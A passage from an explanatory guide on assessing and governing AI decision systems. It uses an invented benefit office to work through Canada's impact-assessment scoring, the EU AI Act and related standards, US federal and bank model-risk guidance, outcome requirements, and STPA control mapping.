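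Training compute is still a sensible first filter for frontier developers. They can estimate it before training ends, it is hard to dispute, and it broadly correlates with capability. It also makes up for a weakness in ranking systems by consequence, which only covers uses that someone has already identified. A general model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is dangerous even if no customer's inventory lists that use.

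However, a compute figure doesn't show how an organisation uses the model. The same model can draft a party invitation or a letter refusing somebody housing. The threshold also becomes less informative as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of training. The Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including how many users it has. But compute is close to useless for a deployer ranking its own systems. At the invented office, it would rank the chatbot that drafts letters far above the model that leads to stopped payments.

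### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government ranks systems by consequence using a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This applies even when a human makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it produces a score that an officer sees while deciding.

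The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact on people and the data. They are worth up to 169 points, which make up the raw score. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77. The calculation is short:

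- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, which takes 62 points, the current score is the raw score minus 15%.
- The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level.

In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant that helps staff with a backlog of pay cases, the deduction lowered the raw score from 54 to 46, which put the assistant at Level II. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, with different questions, so these points aren't directly comparable with the current totals.

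The level determines what the department must do. The requirements in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability and testing, so a department should check the table against the current text.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Human involvement | Staff training | Approval to operate |
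|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Not required | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Required, with published findings | Not required | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | Required, with published findings | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Required, with at least two experts and published findings | A human makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with checks on completion | Treasury Board |

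Departments have other duties at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions. From Level II upwards, they must also give anyone refused a benefit an explanation of their own case. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final result.

Severe harm on its own carries little weight in the final level because the scoring adds points across all the areas. The questions on impact are worth at most 52 points, slightly fewer than those on data. No real system would score the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere, but one that did would reach 31%, which is Level II ("moderate").

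The deduction is all or nothing, so a system with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction and one with 62 gets the full 15%. Many of those points are for having a procedure, such as a documented process for testing data for bias. A questionnaire can't establish whether the procedure works in practice.

### Scoring the benefit office

Suppose the invented office were a Canadian federal department. The table below uses the current tool's maximums. The office's points are illustrative. They follow the weights in published assessments where possible, but those assessments used the earlier version of the tool, so a real assessment could produce a different total.

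On the project questions, the office gets 3 points for public scrutiny, 3 for vulnerable clients and perhaps 4 for very high stakes. On the data questions, it gets 4 points for using personal information, 2 because the decision affects the same people the information describes, 4 for combining several sources, 4 for connecting to other systems and smaller amounts for the remaining questions. It gets 1 more point because the decision is about social assistance.

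The office can't answer six of the risk questions. It doesn't know whether the system creates barriers for disabled people, whether the model uses protected characteristics, or how the supplier collected the training data. The other three concern the model's performance for different groups and the quality of its data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells users who don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. The table shows the result under that instruction and the result if the supplier's answers turn out to be unfavourable.

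| Area | Maximum | Unknown answers scored lowest | Unfavourable answers from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 26 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 23 | 28 |
| Raw score | 169 | 74 (44%) | 90 (53%) |
| Level before any deduction | | II | III |

Six unanswered questions are enough to lower the system from Level III, where a human has to make the final decision, to Level II, where the office could let the software stop payments by itself. An office that asks its supplier fewer questions therefore gets a lower score and lighter duties.

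The last step is mitigation, which is worth up to 77 points. If the office earns 41, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. If it writes enough procedures to reach 62, its impact score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and it returns to Level II.

A sensible assessor would calculate the score both ways and compare the results with the directive's description of each level. Level II decisions usually have short-term effects that are likely to be reversible, while the effects of Level III decisions can be difficult to reverse. A wrongly stopped payment can end in eviction, so the office should treat the fraud model as Level III whatever its score.

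### Three depths of assessment

Few organisations have the resources to examine every system closely. Dutch organisations told the Algemene Rekenkamer that a full assessment takes a lot of time and that they were unsure when it was good enough. One complained that developers were spending much of their time on accountability tasks instead of building systems. Some organisations therefore start with a quick scan and use the result to decide whether to go further.

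The effort figures in the next table are rough planning estimates for assessing one system at an organisation like the invented office. A department with several suppliers and sites would need more effort.

| Depth | What happens | Approximate effort | Reasons to go deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short self-check | The person responsible for the system answers set questions, and a colleague from another team challenges the answers | Half a day to a day | An important answer is unknown, or the system can affect someone's home, income, health or liberty |
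| Document and interview review | Someone outside the team reads contracts, test results, complaints and minutes, and interviews staff | 5–10 working days | Staff accounts conflict with the records, appeals often succeed, or nobody can show that a key control works |
| Full audit with testing | An independent assessor also tests the model and its reviewers, samples real cases and reports against stated requirements | 30–60 working days | A serious incident or major change calls for a repeat |

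The Canadian questionnaire could serve as the self-check. Anyone may reuse it for free. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes for the earlier version, which had about 80 questions. Gathering the information will usually take longer than filling in the form.

The Dutch audit office's work shows what extra depth can add. Its 2024 survey covered 433 systems but accepted what organisations reported about them. In 2022, it audited only nine algorithms in depth and found that six failed basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Nine are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the auditors could tell the organisations responsible for those six that something was wrong.

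Some changes should reopen an assessment even if nobody has complained. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, a department needs a new questionnaire if it upgrades a system's analytical abilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. It doesn't need one for security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that leaves the model working much as before. The benefit office should also reopen the assessment if it lowers the threshold for flags or cuts the time caseworkers have to review them, because either change could increase wrongful stops without altering the model.

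Suppose the invented office has 12 systems on its list. Self-checks of all 12 at half a day each would take 6 days, reviews of the two most worrying systems at 8 days each would take 16, and a full audit of the fraud model would take 40. The total is 62 working days, compared with 480 for full audits of all 12 at the same rate. The fraud model should go to the document and interview review without waiting for a perfect score, since the office already knows that the model affects people's income and that the supplier hasn't answered basic questions.

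### What a ten-person organisation can do

A small organisation can do a useful assessment in about two days. For example, a hypothetical advice charity with ten staff might use a chatbot to draft letters and a transcription tool for client interviews. One person could spend a morning listing the tools, including AI features in the charity's email and office software, and switch off those nobody needs. Another could compare 20 recent letters with the case notes and count the factual errors. The charity could then decide that a named adviser must check every letter before it goes out, and that anyone may stop using a tool after a serious mistake.

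The charity should also ask its suppliers where client data goes, whether they train models on it and how they announce changes. It can't test the underlying models properly and shouldn't claim to. A single page recording the tools, the errors found and the decisions made is enough for a charity like this. It should repeat the assessment once a year or when it adopts something new.

The Australian National Audit Office recommends that governance be proportionate to the risk, scale and maturity of an organisation's use of AI. Headcount is a poor substitute for any of these. A ten-person company that sells tenant-screening scores to hundreds of landlords could affect more people than the benefit office does, so it would need a full audit. If the charity began using AI to decide which clients got an adviser, two days would no longer be enough for its assessment. The charity would have to pay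 for outside help, share an assessor with similar charities, or leave that decision to its staff.

### Ratings that come out too low

Rating a system too low is the most serious mistake, because a low rating usually ends discussion of the system. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, and the department can then close the cases with no predicted change. The department gave the model 30 points on the earlier version of the questionnaire, which made it Level I, with no expert review.

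The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. It acknowledged that, at worst, the model could classify someone who was owed more money as "no change". But it used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects would be reversible and why there would be little impact on rights or equality. Level I may still be right, since the model deals with ended or dormant claims, officers check a random sample, and they recalculate if a client asks. But a person who doesn't know she is owed money is unlikely to ask, and a reader can't judge from the department's paragraph how often that happens. By comparison, the pay-case assistant, whose assessors had described their clients as vulnerable, had a raw score of 54, even though it ran on synthetic data and staff made every decision.

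A system can also fall outside the rules because of how somebody describes it. The Canadian scope guide leaves out systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. An official could have described Robodebt's averaging that way, although it was not the calculation the law required. The person classifying a system should therefore check the system's rule against the law before calling that rule simple.

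Splitting one system into several has a similar effect. The benefit office might list a tool that selects claims, a tool that drafts letters asking for evidence and a tool that closes files when no reply arrives. None of them looks very serious alone, but together they can end someone's benefit. The Government of Canada includes in its scope systems that make only one of the decisions leading to the final one. An organisation can avoid the problem by rating the whole process, from the first data to the effect on the claimant.

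Errors from separate systems can add up. If each of three tools wrongly affected 2% of the office's 40,000 claimants each year, and the errors were independent, about 2,350 people a year would experience at least one. If the errors fell on the same people each time, only 800 would be affected, but each would have three problems to sort out at once. An assessor can look for that overlap, for instance among claimants with irregular earnings, if the inventory records who each system affects.

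Someone outside the project should also recheck a random sample of the low ratings. If 10 of 40 entries rated low-risk deserved a higher rating, a careful check of five would find at least one of them about 78% of the time.

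## Choosing the requirements to assess against

An assessor who arrives at the invented benefit office without stated requirements has only personal standards to judge it by. One assessor might think ten minutes is plenty to review a fraud flag, while another might think it's rushed. The office couldn't dispute either opinion, because nobody had told it how long a review should take, and next year's assessor couldn't tell whether the office had improved. Agreeing the requirements before anyone looks at the evidence also makes it harder for an assessor to settle, even unconsciously, on a standard that the office happens to meet.

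A fixed list of requirements can draw an assessor's attention away from problems that nobody anticipated. The assessor should report these problems too, but separately from the verdict on the agreed requirements.

### Making "effective oversight" checkable

Laws and standards mostly state requirements in general terms. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager could read these requirements and sincerely believe that the benefit office complies.

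An assessor can make such a duty checkable by asking, for each important word, what would be different at the office if it weren't true. The assessor then turns the answer into a condition that states what evidence is needed and at what point the office fails, so that two assessors would apply it in the same way. It helps to try the condition on a few past cases before the assessment starts.

"Support", for example, must include enough time. Suppose experienced caseworkers at the invented office take an average of 30 minutes to review a flag carefully. Reviewing 40 flags a week then takes 20 hours. If the rota allows only 8 hours, caseworkers have 12 minutes per flag.

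| Part of the duty | Requirement at the invented office | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | A named caseworker who has passed a test on what the score means reviews each flag | Assignment list and test results | A payment stops without a named, qualified reviewer |
| Authority | That caseworker can clear a flag alone on the same day | System permissions and a trial on a dummy claim | Clearing a flag needs a second signature |
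| Support | The rota provides 30 minutes per flag, or 20 hours in a normal week | Rotas and absence records | The time available falls below 30 minutes per flag in any week |
| Record | The caseworker writes a reason for each decision, and the office keeps it until the time for appeal has passed | A random sample of decisions | A decision has no reason, or only a stock phrase |

If clearing a flag requires an absent manager's signature, the office fails the authority requirement, and nobody has to debate what "effective" means. The time requirement covers the time available for a review rather than the time spent, because a rule that every review must last 30 minutes would encourage caseworkers to leave easy cases open on their screens.

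Someone still has to choose the thresholds. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published lists of AI risks and argue that almost all of them only name the risks. They show how to go further with published tests of whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses entered earlier. The model revealed none when simply asked, 51% after it was shown one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three. They convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grade the model on its worst result, because an average would hide how quickly its protection failed.

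Galdon Clavell and her colleagues at the auditing company Eticas start their most severe band at 60% for data that a user supplied but at 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user has some awareness of the exposure only in the first case. That is reasonable, but another auditor could defend different numbers. Eticas has published the thresholds for this example but kept most of the others private. An organisation under assessment should insist on seeing the thresholds that apply to it, because it can't challenge the grade without them.

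### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the invented office were in an EU country, its fraud model would probably be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The supplier would then need a quality management system, which is a documented set of policies and procedures for building and maintaining the product. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 things these policies and procedures must cover, including testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, and an accountability framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff.

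As a deployer, the benefit office would have to appoint suitable overseers, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and tell claimants that it was using it. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal can take longer than that, so an office that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to reconstruct a disputed decision.

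Under Article 27 of the Act, public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. This gives an assessor a dated record of what the organisation expected at launch.

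The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data-protection assessment for this purpose. It also instructs the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps supervise the Act, to produce a template questionnaire. Reuse will save work, but the assessor should check that the reused parts cover people who wrongly lose payments.

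The same regulation weakened the general duty on staff AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but now only have to take measures to support its development. An office could meet the new wording by offering a course that taught caseworkers very little. The separate duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems is stricter, so it is better to assess against.

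The European Union also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems:

- For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

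The invented office bought its model before December 2027, so it might have until August 2030 to meet these duties if nobody significantly changes the design. A private employer with an equally old hiring tool could remain exempt indefinitely. An assessor working in December 2026 can use the duties as criteria by agreement, but can't report a failure to meet them as a breach of the law.

The Act often lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The supplier of a benefits model can do this. Under the alternative procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. That procedure mainly concerns biometric systems among the listed uses. The benefit office should therefore ask to see the supplier's evidence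 as well as its declaration of conformity.

### The European quality standard and ISO/IEC 42001

The supplier can now use a European standard, EN 18286, to meet the quality-management duty. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Because of that citation, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

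EN 18286 is voluntary, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards still under development. The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. A supplier could have an excellent procedure for testing its models and still sell a model that is wrong about 70% of the people it flags.

Delays in preparing the standards were among the reasons the EU gave for amending the Act. The way the standards bodies write them is also disputed. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An assessor who adopts a standard also adopts its drafters' choices about what to leave out, so it helps to know who the drafters were.

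A supplier's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't fill the same role. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two. Article 17 of the Act requires design checks for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation's processes and lets it choose its controls. BSI also found nothing in the standard that matched the Act's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

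ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage for the benefit office because it also applies to organisations that only use AI, while EN 18286 is for those that provide it. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An organisation that adopts it can ask an independent body for a certificate, but the organisation defines which activities the certificate covers and must justify the controls it leaves out. An assessor should read both the scope and the justifications before relying on the certificate, because the fraud model might be outside the certified activities.

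### US federal rules and the NIST framework

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such systems. They must test a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a remedy or appeal, and consider feedback from users and the public.

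An agency that can't comply must stop using the system for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Waivers are especially useful to an assessor because each one records which official accepted a risk and why. The memorandum doesn't bind states, cities or private companies, so a local benefit office in the United States could use it only as a model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its recommendations under four functions: govern (set roles and policies), map (understand the system's context and risks), measure (test and track those risks) and manage (act on them). One recommendation is to assign responsibility for switching off a system whose results no longer match its intended use. For the invented office, the assessor could turn this into a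 requirement that a named manager, with a named deputy, can suspend the fraud model within one working day.

NIST doesn't issue certificates for following the framework, and each organisation chooses which recommendations to apply, so a company that claims to be "aligned with NIST" may have done a great deal or very little. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider frameworks like this one too abstract to run an audit from. That is fair, but the framework can still help an assessor find topics that a list of requirements has missed.

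### Bank guidance on model risk

US regulators set formal expectations for the people and processes around banks' models long before the current interest in AI. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance covering models such as credit scores and loss forecasts. The guidance is known at the Federal Reserve as letter SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Regulators expected banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and review each model at least once a year.

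On 17 April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main types of check but lets their timing depend on the model, its use and how often it changes. A bank can therefore spend less on trivial models, but assessors lose the simple test of asking for the date of the last annual review.

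A model's materiality largely determines how much scrutiny it gets. The Federal Reserve bases materiality on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions. A model that calculates how much money to set aside for bad loans across a large mortgage portfolio is highly material, while one that picks the colour of a marketing email is not. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it and watch for changes that could make it material. A model's complexity, assumptions and data also affect its risk, and banks should consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or assumptions.

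An assessor can't apply this idea unchanged to the benefit office, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a wrongly stopped payment saves the office money, at least until an appeal succeeds. The office would have to define materiality by the harm to claimants. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

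The most transferable idea is "effective challenge". In SR 11-7 it depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the risk and bring about appropriate changes. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An analyst who finds a serious fault but can't get a meeting with the director lacks that standing.

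At the invented office, the requirement could be that someone outside the team that bought the model reviews it every year, and that the director records what changed as a result or why nothing did. If five years of reviews have changed nothing, the assessor should check whether anyone took the reviewers seriously, though the model may also be unusually good.

The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate models they buy as well as models they build, but accepts that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, then check for itself whether the model remains accurate and suitable. The benefit office can make that check without seeing any code. It can take a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, investigate them properly, and compare the findings with the supplier's accuracy figures. If an organisation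 urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance recommends explaining the model's limits to the people concerned, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank may also need it if it has many complex models or activities beyond ordinary community banking. Asset size is also an imperfect measure of possible harm. A $5 billion bank that lends mainly through an automated score could reject more applicants than a much larger bank whose staff decide each loan.

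The SR 26-2 guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the largest banks, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An assessor can use the guidance as a well-developed set of criteria, but a bank that falls short of it hasn't necessarily broken any rule.

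### What the exclusion of generative and agentic AI leaves to banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded these technologies because both are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain in scope. For anything out of scope, the guidance directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose appropriate controls.

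A bank might use a statistical score to rank loan applications and a language model to summarise each applicant's file for the loan officer. The guidance covers only the score, even though a made-up missed payment in the summary could get the application rejected. Without departing from the guidance, one bank might put the language model through its full validation process, while another might treat it as office software and let the technology department approve it.

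Each bank must therefore decide for itself which tools belong in the excluded group, what tests they must pass, who can challenge their use and who can switch them off. Much of the guidance would still suit a summarising tool. The bank could state the tool's purpose, compare a few hundred summaries with the original files, and repeat the comparison when the vendor changes the model. Other parts fit the excluded tools badly, because the guidance is about models that produce quantitative estimates, and an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result. An assessor should ask for the bank's own written rules and assess the bank against them. If the bank has none, the assessor should report that as a governance finding.

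The exclusion may not last. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### How the sources compare

| Source | People | Processes | Decisions | Whom it binds | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider duties | Defined responsibilities for managers and staff | Quality system, testing, monitoring after sale | Managing changes to the system | Providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Usually the provider's own assessment; an outside body's for some systems |
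| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Monitoring, logs, incident reports | Suspending a risky system; for some deployers, assessing effects on rights before use | Deployers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | The deployer's records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competence and defined roles | Management system with selectable controls | Regular review by senior management | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Internal audit or an independent certificate |
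| NIST framework | Defined roles and training | Mapping, measuring and managing risks | Whether to proceed, and when to switch off | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The organisation's own account |
| M-25-21 | Trained operators and human oversight | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | Written waivers; stopping systems that don't comply | US federal agencies | Agency records |
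| SR 26-2 | Independent experts with influence | Validation, monitoring, model inventory | Approving, adjusting or limiting a model | Nobody; most relevant to large US banks | The bank's own records |

The benefit office should start with the rules that bind it, including ordinary benefit law, and fill the gaps from other sources. The AI Act is the strongest source on the authority of individual overseers, and SR 26-2 is the strongest on independent challenge. Adopting every source in full would add little because they overlap. Several require monitoring, for example, and a single well-written requirement can satisfy them all.

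### Good management and bad results

These sources mostly contain management requirements, which concern how an organisation runs its work. None of them sets a maximum share of decisions that may be wrong. An outcome requirement would limit the harm, for example by stating that no more than 20% of stopped payments may have been stopped wrongfully.

The invented office could satisfy the management requirements and still far exceed that limit. Suppose an assessor finds its written AI policy, named owner for the fraud model, training records, complaints procedure and minutes of quarterly reviews all in order. But the team reviews flags in a hurry, so 770 of the 1,370 stopped payments (56%) are wrongful stops. This doesn't show up in the quarterly reviews because they measure how many flags the team has processed.

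An organisation can also get good results without meeting management requirements. Two experienced caseworkers might review flags carefully without a written procedure and keep the wrongful share to 19%, within the limit. The claimants would be much better off, but only until one of the caseworkers retired. Management requirements can help an organisation maintain good results when staff change. An assessor can also check them before anyone has been harmed, which matters most for rare disasters.

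An outcome requirement works only if the outcome is measured accurately. Suppose the office counted only successful appeals as errors, and one in ten of the 770 wrongly treated claimants appealed and won. It would record 77 errors among 1,370 stopped payments, report an error rate of under 6%, and pass easily. The requirement should specify that someone independent rechecks a random sample of stopped payments, whether or not the claimants complained. A sample of 100 would be enough to tell an office with a 56% error rate from one with 19%.

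The office could also meet the limit by clearing every flag, which would produce no wrongful stops and catch no fraud. A second requirement, such as upholding at least 90% of the correct flags, could prevent this.

For high-consequence systems, an assessor should include both management and outcome requirements, and a good score on one should never offset a failure on the other. The 20% limit is a judgement about how many people may wrongly lose their income so that the office can catch fraud. Someone accountable for the service should make that judgement, because if the assessor picks the number, nobody at the office has to defend it. That person should consult claimants' representatives and put the reasons in writing.

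## Finding who decides and judging the decisions

A limit on wrongful stops has no effect unless somebody can change the system when the office exceeds the limit. Before judging any decision, an assessor should therefore find out who can change the system's behavior and what information each of those people receives. Job titles are a poor guide to who has this power. It is better to ask when each person last used it and to check the record, because a manager who has never changed the threshold may discover in an emergency that only the supplier can edit it.

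### Mapping control with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for drawing such a map and finding its weak points. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Their *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although pilots didn't break the same pedals in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder. Stronger pedals would have hidden the cause, which was missing feedback.

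The method has four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that the people concerned value and find it unacceptable to lose. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

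Control here means making decisions to reach a goal, usually with authority over whoever carries them out, though they may still disobey. A claimant's complaint can trigger a response, but it counts as feedback rather than control because she has no authority over the office.

The two main losses the fictional benefit office must prevent are a claimant losing income she is entitled to and public money going to fraud. The matching hazards are a valid claim whose payment has been stopped and a fraudulent claim that is still being paid. Causes, such as a tired caseworker, are left out of the hazards because naming one this early tends to make the others easier to miss. The next table shows the control structure.

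| Who | What they can change | Feedback they need | Whether they get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or tribunal | Overturn a stop or order a change of practice | Appeals and complaint figures | Only when a claimant appeals |
| Director, who bought the model | Renew, suspend or end its use | Wrongful stops and complaints | No, because the complaints desk logs letters as general enquiries |
| Team manager | The threshold and the rota | Time per flag and the share of wrong flags cleared | Only the number of flags processed |
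| Caseworker | Clear a flag or stop a payment | The facts of the claim and the fate of earlier stops | The facts, but not the fate of earlier stops |
| Supplier | The model and its updates | Which flags were wrong | No |

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to "stop payment".

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the invented office | Existing safeguard |
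|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A caseworker clears a correct flag, and a fraudulent claim stays in payment | A team leader rechecks some cleared flags |
| Somebody takes it when it causes a hazard | A caseworker stops a valid claim because of an out-of-date address | Her own review of the claim |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Payment stops before the claimant has received the letter asking for evidence | The software blocks a stop until 14 days after the letter |
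| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Payment stays stopped for weeks after the claimant has sent the missing document | None |

The last row shows that a safeguard is missing. The office could make every stop expire after four weeks unless a caseworker renews it and gives a reason. Suppose hurried review produces 770 wrongful stops a year that last ten weeks on average, for a total of 7,700 weeks of lost income. If caseworkers renewed none of them, the total would be at most 3,080 weeks. They would probably renew some, so the real gain would be smaller. They would also have to renew the 600 correct stops, or the office would start paying fraudulent claims again.

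The other missing safeguard, from the fourth step, is feedback on decisions. A caseworker might review a valid claim and still stop it because she believes flags are usually right. At this office 70% of them are wrong, but nobody tells her which of her stops a tribunal later overturned, so she has no reason to change her mind. The office should send the result of every appeal and recheck to the caseworker who made the decision, and monthly totals to the manager, the director and the supplier.

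In STPA, analysts assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists. The second row of the table shows why this makes sense, since the safeguard there is the attention of the same person who makes the mistake. The method doesn't estimate how often each failure will happen, so an assessor still has to decide which ones to fix first.

### STPA applied to AI and automated decisions

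Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use a tool called Avola when they decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and contains no trained model, but the case is otherwise similar to the benefit office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) analyses it by combining STPA with interviews and workshops involving eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's staff and civil society organisations.

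They traced how a single error could get past one safeguard after another. Out-of-date personal data leads Avola to a wrong recommendation, and the caseworker accepts it, perhaps because disagreeing would mean justifying herself to quality-assurance staff. The citizen's complaint then goes back to the same caseworker. The municipality kept no error figures, and its own rights assessment called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without figures, perhaps nobody would notice a pattern and ask the developer to fix it. An ombudsman who then took up the case would learn only that somebody had carried out "legal tests" before launch.

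These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment they read. No frontline caseworkers or developers took part, so the account of why a caseworker might accept a bad recommendation is second-hand. The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the method, and one pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. De Troya's team list nine types of unsafe action and the handbook lists four, but most of the extra ones, such as an action of the wrong size, are forms of taking an action that causes a hazard.

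In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, automated insulin dosing, and image generators used to make storyboards. They concluded that its main steps carry over to AI with some adaptation, and that it helps an analyst trace a harm to the people who could prevent it. Both medical systems were still in development, so the study can't show whether STPA prevents harm in use. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adds that staff training and government regulation can also be mapped as controllers. An assessor can then ask how the people who run a training course would find out if it wasn't working.

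Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they developed STPA, and none of these AI studies compared it with a careful set of interviews. A more modest case for using it at a benefit office is that it takes a day or two and makes an assessor ask about feedback, which people rarely mention unprompted.

### Duties that fall between supplier and deployer

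The gaps on such a map often lie between the organisation that built a system and the one that uses it. The 2022 Dutch audit, in which six of nine government algorithms failed basic requirements, found two clear examples.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers algorithms from different policy areas. The auditors looked for ones that were in use, affected citizens or businesses, and carried a high risk of careless use. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had written one in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, with ethical questions in all four.

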